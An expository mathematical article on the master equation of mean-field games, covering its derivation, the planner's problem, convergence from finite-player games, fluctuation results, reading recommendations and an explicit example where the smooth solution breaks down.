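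The equation appears in several notations. Mou and Zhang maximise a utility, so their value function is $-U$ and their optimal velocity is $+D_pH$. They also omit the factor $\sqrt2$ from the noise, which puts a factor $\tfrac12$ in front of the second derivatives. Bensoussan and colleagues define the Hamiltonian as a minimum, which reverses its sign, and include $F$ in it. Cardaliaguet and colleagues shorten $D_xU(t,y,m)$ to $D_xU$ inside the transport integral, which makes it easy to overlook that the gradient there belongs to a player at $y$. Their first-order equation also misprints $D_mU(t,x,m,y)$ in this integral as $D_mU(t,y,m,y)$.

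The equation changes slightly in some models. If the game has no final date and players discount future costs at rate $r$, $rU$ replaces $-\partial_tU$ and the final condition disappears. If the cost of moving or the law of motion depends on the distribution, the Hamiltonian becomes $H(x,m,p)$. In a mean-field game of controls, players also respond to others' controls, such as the average rate at which other traders sell, so the relevant distribution is the joint distribution of states and controls. Because the players' current controls depend on each other, finding them requires solving another fixed-point problem at every moment.

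### Why the equation is nonlocal

Evaluating the transport term at $x$ requires the gradient $D_xU(t,y,m)$ at every $y$ where there are players, whereas an ordinary differential operator uses only the values of a function near the point of evaluation. For a household in the middle of the wealth distribution, for example, $U$ depends on how the rich and the poor will save, and their saving depends on the slope of $U$ at their own levels of wealth.

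The nonlocal term can make the comparison principle fail. In a single-agent problem, this principle says that raising the costs in every state cannot lower the minimum achievable cost. Mou and Zhang show that the master equation does not satisfy a comparison principle in general, even when it has a unique smooth solution.

The emissions example illustrates the failure. Without the penalty, the final cost is $G=k\bar m$. Each firm's own effect on the average is negligible, so no firm has a reason to cut its emissions, and $U=k\bar m$. Adding the penalty $\tfrac12x^2$ raises the final cost or leaves it unchanged in every state. But for a firm with $x=0$, when $k=1$, $\bar m=10$ and one unit of time is left, the expected cost falls from $10$ to $\log2+5\approx5.7$, because the penalty makes the other firms cut their emissions by half on average.

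Mou and Zhang point out that comparison also typically fails for the values of games with finitely many players whose interests are not directly opposed. The failure is a serious problem for the master equation because the standard theory of viscosity solutions, which defines non-smooth solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations, relies on comparison to prove uniqueness.

### The planner's problem

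The master equation contains a Hamiltonian and comes from dynamic programming, but it is not a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with $(x,m)$ as the state. In such an equation, the decision-maker would choose the motion of both $x$ and $m$, whereas a player in a mean-field game chooses only the motion of $x$. The population's velocity appears in the transport term, outside the minimum over $\alpha$. Carmona and Delarue identify this term as the one that rules out the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman reading.

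A central planner who chooses everybody's velocity does control $m$. Carmona and Delarue describe the difference as the order of the steps. In the game, each player first optimises against a fixed path of distributions, and one then looks for a path that the optimal behaviour reproduces. The planner accounts for how the choice of velocities changes the path while optimising.

Let $V(t,m)$ be the lowest average cost that the planner can achieve. Without common noise, and with the costs used here, Bensoussan and colleagues' equation for it becomes

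$$-\partial_tV+\int\Big[H\big(y,D_mV(t,m,y)\big)-\mathrm{div}_yD_mV(t,m,y)\Big]dm(y)=\int F(y,m)\,dm(y),$$

with $V(T,m)=\int G(y,m)\,dm(y)$. This is a true Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and its state is the distribution. Bensoussan and colleagues then differentiate it in $m$. They treat $m$ as a square-integrable function whose total mass need not be 1, so the flat derivative $W(t,x,m)=\frac{\delta V}{\delta m}(t,m,x)$ has no free constant. It turns out that $W$ satisfies the master equation of a game in which the running cost is

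$$F(x,m)+\int\frac{\delta F}{\delta m}(y,m,x)\,dm(y),$$

and the final cost has the same correction, with $G$ in place of $F$. The integral is the cost that an additional player at $x$ imposes on all the others, which economists call an externality. Players in the game ignore it, so it is missing from their equation. *On The Interpretation Of The Master Equation* (2015) describes the game's equation as the simpler of the two for this reason.

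Consider the firms again, without the penalty. In the game nobody acts, and each firm's cost is $k\bar m$. The planner has every firm cut its emissions at speed $k$, which gives

$$V(t,m)=k\bar m-\tfrac12k^2\tau .$$

For $k=1$, $\bar m=10$ and $\tau=1$, the planner's average cost is 9.5, compared with 10 in the game. The correction to the final cost is $kx$, so if a government charged each firm $k$ per unit of final emissions, self-interested firms would choose what the planner wants. This is the familiar argument for taxing pollution at the rate of the damage it does.

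In Carmona and Delarue's version of the planner's problem, the unknown is the cost $\hat V(t,x,m)$ of one individual who follows the planner's rule. The optimal velocity is

$$-D_pH\Big(x,\ D_x\hat V(t,x,m)+\int D_m\hat V(t,y,m,x)\,dm(y)\Big).$$

The integral adds up what a small move by a person at $x$ does to everyone else. In the game, the corresponding formula contains only $D_xU(t,x,m)$.

A game is called a potential game if $F$ and $G$ are flat derivatives of two functions $\mathcal F(m)$ and $\mathcal G(m)$. Such a game has a corresponding planner, who minimises the population's moving costs plus $\mathcal F$ along the way and $\mathcal G$ at the end. The gradient of the planner's value gives the players' equilibrium behaviour, and $U$ is the value's flat derivative. The planner is fictitious because $\mathcal F$ generally differs from the players' average cost.

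### The mean-field system as characteristics

One can solve a simple transport equation such as $\partial_t\varphi+b\cdot\nabla\varphi=0$ by following its characteristics, the curves that move with velocity $b$. The function $\varphi$ is constant along each curve, so one can find its value at any point by following the curve to a time at which $\varphi$ is known. Cardaliaguet and colleagues credit Lions with observing that the master equation is a kind of transport equation on the space of distributions, with the mean-field system as its characteristics.

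To see this without common noise, suppose that $U$ is a smooth solution. Start the population from $m_0$ at time $t_0$ and let everybody use the rule that $U$ prescribes:

$$\partial_tm-\Delta m-\mathrm{div}\Big(m\,D_pH\big(x,D_xU(t,x,m(t))\big)\Big)=0,\qquad m(t_0)=m_0 .$$

Now set $u(t,x)=U(t,x,m(t))$. By the chain rule and then the master equation,

$$\begin{aligned}\partial_tu&=\partial_tU+\int\Big[\mathrm{div}_yD_mU-D_mU\cdot D_pH\big(y,D_xU(t,y,m(t))\big)\Big]dm(t,y)\\&=-\Delta u+H(x,Du)-F(x,m(t)).\end{aligned}$$

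The remaining equation has no derivatives in $m$. It is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation of the mean-field system, so the pair $(u,m)$ solves that system.

In the emissions example with the penalty, average emissions at time $t$ are proportional to $1+T-t$. The last term of $U$, $k\bar m(t)/(1+T-t)$, is therefore constant along the path and equals the final damage $k\bar m(T)$.

Conversely, one can start from the $U$ obtained by solving the mean-field system for every $(t_0,m_0)$. Because $u(t_0+h,x)=U(t_0+h,x,m(t_0+h))$, differentiating in $h$ at $h=0$ gives the master equation. Finding even one characteristic requires solving a fixed-point problem, unlike in ordinary transport.

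The difficult part is to show that $U$ is smooth enough in $m$ for this calculation. Cardaliaguet and colleagues do so by perturbing the initial distribution in a direction $\mu_0$ and working out how the whole equilibrium responds. To first order, the change $v$ in the value and the change $\mu$ in the population solve a linear system:

$$\begin{aligned}-\partial_tv-\Delta v+D_pH(x,Du)\cdot Dv&=\int\frac{\delta F}{\delta m}(x,m(t),y)\,d\mu(t,y),\\\partial_t\mu-\Delta\mu-\mathrm{div}\big(\mu\,D_pH(x,Du)\big)&=\mathrm{div}\big(m\,D^2_{pp}H(x,Du)\,Dv\big).\end{aligned}$$

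Its conditions are $\mu(t_0)=\mu_0$ and $v(T,x)=\int\frac{\delta G}{\delta m}(x,m(T),y)\,d\mu(T,y)$. The right-hand side of the population's equation accounts for players who change their behaviour because the value has changed. The solution gives the flat derivative through

$$v(t_0,x)=\int\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(t_0,x,m_0,y)\,d\mu_0(y).$$

Mou and colleagues follow individual players instead, and obtain $D_mU(t,x,m,y)$ over short time horizons from three linear systems. They calculate how moving a player at $y$ changes that player's own path, how the rest of the population reacts, and how both changes affect the cost of a player at $x$. *Unconditional well-posedness of the master equation for monotone mean field games* (Jackson and Mészáros, 2026) avoids characteristics and constructs the solution for games of controls as a limit of value functions from $N$-player games.

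With common noise the characteristics are random. For a fixed state $x$, the value $u_t(x)=U(t,x,m_t)$ satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}du_t={}&\big\{H(x,Du_t)-2\beta\,\mathrm{div}\,v_t-(1+\beta)\Delta u_t-F(x,m_t)\big\}dt+\sqrt{2\beta}\,v_t\cdot dW_t,\\v_t(x)={}&\int D_mU(t,x,m_t,y)\,dm_t(y).\end{aligned}$$

Here $v_t$ is the random vector field that is the third unknown in the stochastic mean-field system. The master equation gives a formula for it, in which $v_t(x)$ is the sensitivity of a player's expected cost to a shift of the entire population. For the firms in the example, it is $k/(1+\tau)$, because one more unit of emissions per firm today adds $1/(1+\tau)$ units to the final average.

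### From a solution to an equilibrium

Carmona and Delarue prove that a smooth solution of the master equation is enough to solve the game. In the present notation, suppose that everybody follows the rule

$$\alpha^*(t,x,m)=-D_pH\big(x,D_xU(t,x,m)\big).$$

A typical player's state then satisfies

$$d\hat X_s=-D_pH\big(\hat X_s,D_xU(s,\hat X_s,m_s)\big)ds+\sqrt2\,dB_s+\sqrt{2\beta}\,dW_s,$$

where $m_s$ is the distribution of $\hat X_s$ conditional on the common noise up to time $s$. Their result has three assumptions:

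1. $U$ is a classical solution, so every derivative in the equation exists in the ordinary sense.
2. The optimal velocity grows at most linearly in its arguments. So do $D_xU$ and the root mean square of $D_mU$ over the population, as functions of $|x|$ and $(\int|y|^2dm)^{1/2}$.
3. The equation for $\hat X$ has a unique solution from every starting time and distribution.

Under these assumptions, the path $m_s$ is an equilibrium of the mean-field game. The growth condition allows a quadratic $U$, as in the emissions example.

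The proof takes the path $m_s$ as given and lets one player try any other control $\alpha$. Apply the chain rule to $U(s,X_s,m_s)$ along that player's path, and use the master equation to replace the terms that describe the population. What is left is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of }\alpha]-U(t,x,m)=\mathbb{E}\int_t^T\Big[L(X_s,\alpha_s)+\alpha_s\cdot D_xU+H(X_s,D_xU)\Big]ds .$$

The growth condition ensures that the random terms average to zero. The integrand is nonnegative by the definition of $H$, and it is zero when $\alpha_s=-D_pH(X_s,D_xU)$. Every control therefore has a cost of at least $U(t,x,m)$, and the proposed rule attains this minimum. The rule is a best response to the path $m_s$ and produces that path, so both equilibrium conditions hold.

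Once $U$ is known, running the population forward in time gives the equilibrium from any starting distribution. Guessing a path and correcting it is unnecessary because solving for $U$ already included the search for a fixed point. If the distribution changes unexpectedly, players put the new $m$ into the same rule.

To use the rule, a player needs to know the time, their own state and the current distribution. In the limiting game, they do not have to observe the distribution directly because, as Mou and Zhang note, the initial distribution and the path of the common noise determine it. This fails with finitely many players, because idiosyncratic shocks do not average out completely and so also move the empirical distribution.

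## Finite games, the limit, and the standard references

The derivation above starts from an infinite population, whereas Lions reached the master equation from finite games, as the expected limit of the Nash system as the number of players grows. He presented it in lectures at the Collège de France, and Bertucci dates the lectures on derivatives with respect to a distribution to 2007–2008. Cardaliaguet wrote up the lectures as *Notes on Mean Field Games*, to which Carmona and Delarue refer readers for the calculus of these derivatives. According to Chassagneux and colleagues, the notes cover the master equation only for players whose paths are deterministic, with solutions understood in the viscosity sense.

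Lions's argument was heuristic. It left open whether the master equation has a smooth solution and whether the equilibria of finite games converge to the mean-field equilibrium. Earlier work had shown that the mean-field rule is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium when $N$ is large, but that result starts from the limit and doesn't show that the exact equilibria of the finite games converge to it.

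A standard way to prove convergence is to bound the functions $v^{N,i}$ and their derivatives uniformly in $N$ and extract a convergent subsequence. Nobody had such bounds for the Nash system. Cardaliaguet and colleagues list the few cases settled by 2015. Lasry and Lions had proved convergence for games in which players minimize their long-run average cost and each equation involves only one player's state. Martino Bardi had proved it for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which have explicit solutions. Markus Fischer and Daniel Lacker had results for open-loop equilibria, in which players do not react to each other's states.

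### From N equations to one

With common noise of strength $\beta$, the Nash system consists of one equation for each player $i$:

$$\begin{aligned}&-\partial_tv^{N,i}-\sum_{j}\Delta_{x_j}v^{N,i}-\beta\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{Tr}\,D^2_{x_jx_k}v^{N,i}+H(x_i,D_{x_i}v^{N,i})\\&\quad-\sum_{j\neq i}D_{x_j}v^{N,i}\cdot\alpha^{N,j}=F(x_i,m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x}),\end{aligned}$$

with $v^{N,i}=G(x_i,m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x})$ at time $T$. Here $\alpha^{N,j}=-D_pH(x_j,D_{x_j}v^{N,j})$ is player $j$'s equilibrium velocity. The last sum on the left describes how the other players' movements change player $i$'s expected cost.

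Suppose the value has the form $v^{N,i}(t,\boldsymbol x)=U(t,x_i,m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x})$, where $U$ does not depend on $N$. The formulas for differentiating a function of an empirical distribution, with $N-1$ in place of $N$, then turn sums over players into integrals over the population.

| Term in the Nash system | Term in the master equation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $-\partial_tv^{N,i}+H(x_i,D_{x_i}v^{N,i})$ | $-\partial_tU+H(x,D_xU)$ | None |
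| $-\sum_j\Delta_{x_j}v^{N,i}$ | $-\Delta_xU-\int\mathrm{div}_yD_mU\,dm$ | Order $1/N$ |
| $-\beta\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{Tr}\,D^2_{x_jx_k}v^{N,i}$ | $-\beta\big(\Delta_xU+2\int\mathrm{div}_xD_mU\,dm+\int\mathrm{div}_yD_mU\,dm+\iint\mathrm{Tr}\,D^2_{mm}U\,dm\,dm\big)$ | None |
| $-\sum_{j\neq i}D_{x_j}v^{N,i}\cdot\alpha^{N,j}$ | $\int D_mU\cdot D_pH(y,D_xU)\,dm$ | Order $1/N$ |

The error in the second row comes from the idiosyncratic noise of the other $N-1$ players. Each of these players contributes a term $\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\mathrm{Tr}\,D^2_{mm}U$, so the total is of order $1/N$.

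The error in the last row arises because players face slightly different distributions. Player $j$ chooses a velocity using $m^{N,j}_{\boldsymbol x}$, which leaves out player $j$, whereas the master equation for player $i$ uses $m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x}$ throughout. The two distributions differ only in the location of one mass of $1/(N-1)$, which is at $x_i$ in $m^{N,j}_{\boldsymbol x}$ and at $x_j$ in $m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x}$. Both errors vanish as $N$ tends to infinity, leaving the master equation.

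### Putting the limit back into the finite game

The calculation assumes that the values have a limit of this form, so it proves nothing about convergence. But it can also run in the other direction. Let $U$ be a smooth solution of the master equation, and define

$$u^{N,i}(t,\boldsymbol x)=U(t,x_i,m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x}).$$

Substituting $u^{N,i}$ for $v^{N,i}$ makes the left-hand side of the Nash system equal to $F(x_i,m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x})+r^{N,i}$, where

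$$\begin{aligned}r^{N,i}={}&-\frac1{N-1}\int\mathrm{Tr}\,D^2_{mm}U(t,x_i,m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x},y,y)\,dm^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x}(y)\\&+\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}D_mU(t,x_i,m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x},x_j)\cdot\Big[D_pH\big(x_j,D_xU(t,x_j,m^{N,j}_{\boldsymbol x})\big)-D_pH\big(x_j,D_xU(t,x_j,m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x})\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

If the derivatives of $U$ are bounded, and $D_xU$ and $D_pH$ are Lipschitz, then $|r^{N,i}|\le C/N$ for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $N$.

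In the emissions example, where firms pay for average emissions $\bar m$, both parts of $r^{N,i}$ are zero. $U$ is linear in $\bar m$, and a firm's speed does not depend on the other firms, so $U$ gives the exact value for every $N$. To get an error, replace the damage $k\bar m$ by $\tfrac12k\bar m^2$. No firm can affect the average emissions of the others, so all firms behave as before, and with $\tau$ units of time left

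$$U(t,x,m)=\frac{x^2}{2(1+\tau)}+\log(1+\tau)+\frac{k\bar m^2}{2(1+\tau)^2}.$$

Now $D^2_{mm}U=k/(1+\tau)^2$, so $r^{N,i}=-\frac{k}{(N-1)(1+\tau)^2}$. Integrating this over the remaining time gives the exact value in the finite game:

$$v^{N,i}(t,\boldsymbol x)=U(t,x_i,m^{N,i}_{\boldsymbol x})+\frac{k}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}.$$

The extra term is the increase in expected damage due to uncertainty. The final average of $N-1$ firms is still slightly random, and this randomness raises the expected damage because the damage is quadratic. For $k=1$, $\tau=1$ and 101 firms, the extra term is 0.005.

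### The convergence theorem

In general, there are $N$ equations with an error of order $1/N$ in each, and since the equations are coupled, the errors could add up to something that does not vanish. Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that they do not. The theorem in their 2015 preprint has these assumptions:

1. All data are periodic in the state, so players in effect move on a torus. This avoids conditions at a boundary or at infinity.
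2. $H$ is smooth, convex in $p$ and globally Lipschitz, and $D^2_{pp}H$ is bounded.
3. $F$ and $G$ are Lipschitz and satisfy Lasry-Lions monotonicity, which means that players prefer to avoid crowds.
4. $F$ and $G$ have two flat derivatives in $m$. $F$ and its flat derivatives have at least three derivatives in the positions, and $G$ and its flat derivatives have at least four.

Under these assumptions the master equation has a unique classical solution $U$, and for all starting times $t_0$ and all positions $\boldsymbol x$,

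$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big|v^{N,i}(t_0,\boldsymbol x)-U(t_0,x_i,m^N_{\boldsymbol x})\big|\le\frac CN .$$

Here $m^N_{\boldsymbol x}$ includes all $N$ players, and $C$ does not depend on $N$, $t_0$ or $\boldsymbol x$. The gap between the finite game and the limit, averaged over the players, is therefore at most of order $1/N$.

The preprint's convexity condition needs a correction. It requires $D^2_{pp}H$ to be at least a positive constant times $1/(1+|p|)$, which no globally Lipschitz $H$ satisfies, because integrating the bound along a ray shows that $D_pH$ would grow at least as fast as $\log|p|$. Ricciardi (2022), in *The Convergence Problem in Mean Field Games with Neumann Boundary Conditions*, requires only that $D^2_{pp}H$ be positive. This suffices because the gradients of the value functions stay in a bounded region, where a continuous positive function is bounded below by a positive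 constant.

For the proof, draw the players' initial positions independently from one distribution and let them follow their true equilibrium strategies. Write $e^i_s$ for the difference $u^{N,i}-v^{N,i}$ along their path at time $s$, and $g^i_s$ for the difference between the gradients in $x_i$. At time $T$ both functions equal $G$, so $e^i_T=0$. Applying Itô's formula to $|e^i_s|^2$ gives

$$\mathbb E|e^i_t|^2+2\,\mathbb E\int_t^T|g^i_s|^2ds\le C\,\mathbb E\int_t^T|e^i_s|\Big(\frac1N+|g^i_s|+\frac1N\sum_{j\neq i}|g^j_s|\Big)ds .$$

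The sum over $j$ accounts for the other players, whose true strategies differ from those given by $U$. Player $j$'s deviation has weight only $C/N$, because $D_{x_j}u^{N,i}=\frac1{N-1}D_mU$. The players are interchangeable, so $\mathbb E|g^j_s|^2$ is the same for all of them, and the sum has about the same effect as player $i$'s own gradient error.

The integral of $|g^i_s|^2$ on the left comes from the idiosyncratic noise and is large enough to absorb the gradient errors on the right. Gronwall's lemma then gives $\mathbb E|e^i_t|^2\le C/N^2$. By the same estimates, the players' paths differ on average by at most $C/N$ from those they would follow if everyone used the rule from $U$ at the empirical distribution.

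The rate is slower if the empirical distribution is replaced by the theoretical one. When player $i$'s position is fixed and $v^{N,i}$ is averaged over independent draws of the others from $m_0$, the average absolute difference under $m_0$ between the result and $U(t_0,\cdot,m_0)$ is at most $CN^{-1/d}$ in dimension $d\ge3$ and $CN^{-1/2}\log N$ in dimension 2. For the paths, the preprint's bound is $CN^{-1/(d+8)}$. On a line this is $CN^{-1/9}$, so halving the bound takes 512 times as many players. The slow rates come from approximating a distribution by a random sample, a difficulty that also arises in games where nobody optimises.

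The convergence argument relies on a smooth $U$ and uses monotonicity only to obtain one. When a smooth $U$ exists for another reason, such as a short time horizon, the finite games still converge to it.

Cardaliaguet and colleagues could not remove the averaging over players in general because they lacked uniform bounds on $v^{N,i}$. Ricciardi proves a stronger form of convergence, in which the largest gap among the players tends to zero, for games without common noise where players stay in a bounded region and are reflected at its boundary. The master equation then has two boundary conditions, one on $D_xU$ when the player is at the boundary and one on $D_mU(t,x,m,y)$ when $y$ is at the boundary.

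### Fluctuations, rare events and finitely many states

The empirical distribution $m^N_t$ of the equilibrium states converges to the mean-field path $m_t$, which is a law of large numbers. Delarue, Lacker and Ramanan (2018) prove the corresponding central limit theorem in *From the master equation to mean field game limit theory*. The rescaled difference $\sqrt N\,(m^N_t-m_t)$ converges in law to the solution of a linear stochastic partial differential equation driven by Gaussian noise, with coefficients that depend on $U$ and $m_t$.

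The difficulty is that the true equilibrium strategies change with $N$. In their place, Delarue and colleagues consider an auxiliary population that follows the rule from $U$:

$$d\bar X_{i,t}=-D_pH\big(\bar X_{i,t},D_xU(t,\bar X_{i,t},m^N_{\bar{\boldsymbol X}_t})\big)dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t+\sqrt{2\beta}\,dW_t .$$

This is an ordinary system of interacting particles whose velocity function is the same for every $N$, so limit theorems for such systems apply. Its paths are within order $1/N$ of the equilibrium paths, whereas the fluctuations are of order $1/\sqrt N$. The difference between the two systems therefore tends to zero even after multiplication by $\sqrt N$.

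The theorem assumes that $U$ is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives in $m$ and further smoothness that depends on the dimension, but it does not require the costs to be monotone. It also requires either a Lipschitz Hamiltonian or a uniform bound on the players' values, which excludes most games with quadratic costs. Delarue and colleagues treat one such game separately, using its explicit solution.

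A companion paper by the same three authors covers large deviations, such as half the population ending up in a state that holds only a tenth of it in the limit. The probability of such an event typically falls exponentially in $N$, so an average error of order $1/N$ is too crude to estimate it. Under stronger assumptions, the paper shows that the equilibrium and auxiliary systems are exponentially close. It also bounds these probabilities for a fixed $N$.

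Erhan Bayraktar and Asaf Cohen, and independently Alekos Cecchin and Guglielmo Pelino, carried out a similar programme for players who jump between finitely many states, without common noise. A distribution is then a list of shares $m_1,\dots,m_K$, and $U$ is a function of finitely many variables. If players in state $y$ move to state $z$ at the equilibrium rate $a_{yz}$, the population changes $U$ at the rate

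$$\sum_{y,z}m_y\,a_{yz}\left(\frac{\partial U}{\partial m_z}-\frac{\partial U}{\partial m_y}\right).$$

Only differences of partial derivatives appear, so the equation never requires changing one share on its own. The rest of the argument is the same. One compares the equilibrium with an interacting particle system that uses $U$, then transfers the limit theorems.

Some convergence proofs do not use the master equation. Ricciardi cites Lacker's work as the main example. These proofs matter for games without a smooth $U$, where the comparison above does not apply.

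### Working with densities

One can derive the mean-field system by considering a representative agent, without mentioning $N$ players. Bensoussan and colleagues showed that one can also derive the master equation without the finite game, although this had seemed impossible. They assumed that the population has a square-integrable density and differentiated in that density as one would in any Hilbert space.

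They begin with the planner's problem, which they call mean-field type control, and differentiate its Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with respect to the density, as described earlier. The game generally has no such equation, so they drop the externality terms from the planner's master equation and check that the solution of the resulting equation reproduces the mean-field system along each path.

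Their equation looks different because they leave the derivatives on the density. Without common noise, in the notation used here, the population terms are

$$-\int\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(t,x,m,y)\Big[\Delta m(y)+\mathrm{div}\big(m(y)\,D_pH(y,D_xU(t,y,m))\big)\Big]dy .$$

Integration by parts moves the derivatives onto $U$ and gives the usual form. Subtracting the common shock from each player's state extends the derivation to common noise. Given the path of the shock, the shifted population follows an ordinary Fokker-Planck equation, and Itô's formula converts the result back to the original variables. Cardaliaguet and colleagues use the same change of variables in their existence proof.

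The approach is short and treats games and control problems together, but it is formal, and Bensoussan and colleagues do not attempt complete proofs. Their second-order Taylor formula also lacks the usual factor $\tfrac12$. A more basic limitation is that their $U$ is defined only on densities, so it cannot be evaluated at the empirical distribution of $N$ players, which has no density. This version of $U$ is therefore not enough by itself to settle the convergence problem.

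### The function that links forward and backward equations

Carmona and Delarue treat the mean-field game as a forward-backward stochastic system, with $U$ as the decoupling field that links the value function to the population's distribution. They derive the equation for $U$ from Itô's formula and illustrate it with a lending game between banks that has an exact solution for every $N$.

Chassagneux and colleagues make this approach rigorous for games without common noise. They replace the two partial differential equations by a system for one typical player:

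$$\begin{aligned}X_s&=\xi+\int_t^sb\big(X_r,Y_r,Z_r,\text{law}(X_r,Y_r)\big)dr+\int_t^s\sigma\big(X_r,Y_r,\text{law}(X_r,Y_r)\big)dB_r,\\Y_s&=g\big(X_T,\text{law}(X_T)\big)+\int_s^Tf\big(X_r,Y_r,Z_r,\text{law}(X_r,Y_r)\big)dr-\int_s^TZ_r\,dB_r .\end{aligned}$$

$X$ is the player's state, and $Y$ is the player's expected remaining cost. $Z$ measures how $Y$ responds to the current shock, and including it keeps $Y$ from depending on future shocks. In another version, based on Pontryagin's maximum principle, $Y$ is the gradient of that cost in the state, so the decoupling field is $D_xU$. The unknowns are finite-dimensional in both versions, but the coefficients depend on the law of the solution.

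The construction of $U$ has three steps:

1. Start the system at time $t$ from a random state $\xi$ with law $m$. When the solution is unique, its law depends only on $m$, so this determines how the population moves.
2. Keep that population fixed and start one player from a given point $x$. Set $U(t,x,m)$ equal to this player's $Y$ at time $t$.
3. Perturb $\xi$ and $x$, and show that the solution responds smoothly. The chain rule then gives the master equation.

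This works if the time horizon is short. For a longer horizon, we can divide the time into short intervals and work backwards, using $U$ at the start of each interval as the final cost for the interval before it. The intervals can keep getting shorter if the gradient of $U$ grows, so the argument needs a bound on this gradient in advance. Chassagneux and colleagues obtain such a bound for monotone games with convex costs or sufficient noise, and for planner's problems with convex costs.

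### Where to read more

Readers new to mean-field games first need the mean-field system, which Cardaliaguet's 2021 short course introduces. The 2014 paper by Carmona and Delarue is an accessible next step because they wrote it as a review and work through the banking example before the general theory. It suits readers who know some stochastic calculus, including those from finance.

Carmona and Delarue's two-volume book, *Probabilistic Theory of Mean Field Games with Applications* (2018), is the most comprehensive reference for the probabilistic approach. Chapter 5 of the first volume explains derivatives with respect to a probability distribution, and the second volume covers common noise and master equations. According to Ricciardi, it also proves convergence on the whole space, under weaker conditions than Cardaliaguet and colleagues assume.

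Cardaliaguet and colleagues give full proofs using partial differential equations in a volume of the Annals of Mathematics Studies. Their proof without common noise is the best place to begin, because it is much shorter than the general one and has its own section. Readers who already have a smooth $U$ and want to study finite populations can go straight to Delarue and colleagues. For readers trained in control theory, the paper by Bensoussan and colleagues is the quickest introduction, and the same authors' short book, *Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control Theory* (2013), treats both problems at greater length.

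The most recent introduction is Bertucci's July 2026 book, based on a 2023 course at the Collège de France. It suits readers who know the mean-field system and want to understand solutions that are not smooth. Its derivation of the master equation applies to any pair of forward and backward equations, whether or not they come from a game.

Bertucci leaves out second derivatives in $m$ but includes common noise through a random parameter $\theta$, such as a price or the state of the climate. If $d\theta_t=b(\theta_t)dt+\sigma(\theta_t)dW_t$, the master equation gains only the ordinary terms $-b\cdot\nabla_\theta U-\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\sigma\sigma^{\top}D^2_\theta U)$. He thinks modellers can often recast common noise this way and avoid the second-order equation. He refers readers to the older books for that equation, and also advises them to learn enough French to follow Lions's lectures.

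## When a solution exists and when it breaks down

The master equation requires each starting distribution to lead to exactly one equilibrium. Whether this holds depends on the time horizon and on how strongly players want to follow each other. The game below has an explicit solution, and its parameter $s$ sets the strength of this preference.

### A game that breaks down

Players move along a line without noise. Each has a running cost of $\tfrac12a^2$ when moving at velocity $a$ and a terminal cost of $\tfrac12(X_T-s\,\bar m_T)^2$, where $X_T$ is the player's final position and $\bar m_T$ is the average final position. Players want to end at the origin if $s=0$, at the average if $s=1$, and at twice the average if $s=2$. If $s$ is negative, they want to end on the opposite side of the origin from the average.

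Let $r$ be the time left and $M$ the current average, and suppose that players expect a final average of $\mu$. The cheapest way to get from $x$ to $y$ is at constant speed, which costs $(y-x)^2/(2r)$. Minimising this plus $\tfrac12(y-s\mu)^2$ gives

$$y=\frac{x+rs\mu}{1+r},\qquad\text{at a total cost of}\quad \frac{(x-s\mu)^2}{2(1+r)} .$$

In equilibrium, the average of $y$ over all players must equal $\mu$, so

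$$\big[1+(1-s)r\big]\,\mu=M .$$

Solving for $\mu$ and substituting it into the cost gives

$$U=\frac{1}{2(1+r)}\left(x-\frac{sM}{1+(1-s)r}\right)^2 .$$

If $s\le1$, the bracket $1+(1-s)r$ is at least 1, and $U$ is smooth for every horizon. If $s>1$, the bracket falls to zero at $r=1/(s-1)$. For example, when $s=2$ and $M=1$, a player at the origin has a cost of 5.3 with half a unit of time left and 105 with 0.9 units left, and the cost tends to infinity as the time left approaches 1. At that horizon the equilibrium condition becomes $0\cdot\mu=M$, so there is no equilibrium if $M\neq0$, and every $\mu$ is an equilibrium if $M=0$.

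At longer horizons the bracket is negative and the condition again has one solution. With $s=2$, $M=1$ and two units of time left, the final average is $-1$. The average passes through zero with exactly one unit of time left, at which point every final average is an equilibrium. The formula gives finite values again at these longer horizons, but they do not continue the smooth solution that starts from the final condition.

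The average in this game moves at constant speed, so the characteristics are straight lines $M=\mu\,[1+(1-s)r]$ in the plane of $r$ and $M$, one for each final average $\mu$. As we go back from the final date, the lines spread apart if $s<1$ and stay parallel if $s=1$. If $s>1$, they converge and all cross at $M=0$, $r=1/(s-1)$.

### Two monotonicity conditions

Two conditions on the costs rule out such crossings. A final cost $G$ satisfies Lasry-Lions monotonicity if, for all distributions $m$ and $m'$,

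$$\int\big(G(x,m)-G(x,m')\big)\,d(m-m')(x)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Roughly, costs rise most in the places that become more crowded. The second condition, displacement monotonicity, compares marginal costs along pairs of random positions. For all square-integrable random variables $X$ and $Y$, however correlated, it requires

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(D_xG(X,\text{law }X)-D_xG(Y,\text{law }Y)\big)\cdot(X-Y)\Big]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

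The same definitions apply to the running cost $F$. In the example $G=\tfrac12(x-s\bar m)^2$, and the only part of $G$ that matters for the first condition is $-s\,x\,\bar m$. The first integral is therefore $-s(\bar m-\bar m')^2$. For the second condition, $D_xG=x-s\bar m$, and the expectation is

$$\mathbb E|X-Y|^2-s\,\big(\mathbb E[X-Y]\big)^2 .$$

The least favourable case for positive $s$ is a constant shift $X-Y=c$, which gives $(1-s)c^2$.

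| Value of $s$ | Lasry-Lions | Displacement | Horizons with a smooth $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s\le0$ | Yes | Yes | All |
| $0<s\le1$ | No | Yes | All |
| $s>1$ | No | No | $r<1/(s-1)$ |

Players with $0<s\le1$ are drawn to the crowd, but the equilibrium is unique because a one-unit change in the expected average shifts each player's response by less than one unit.

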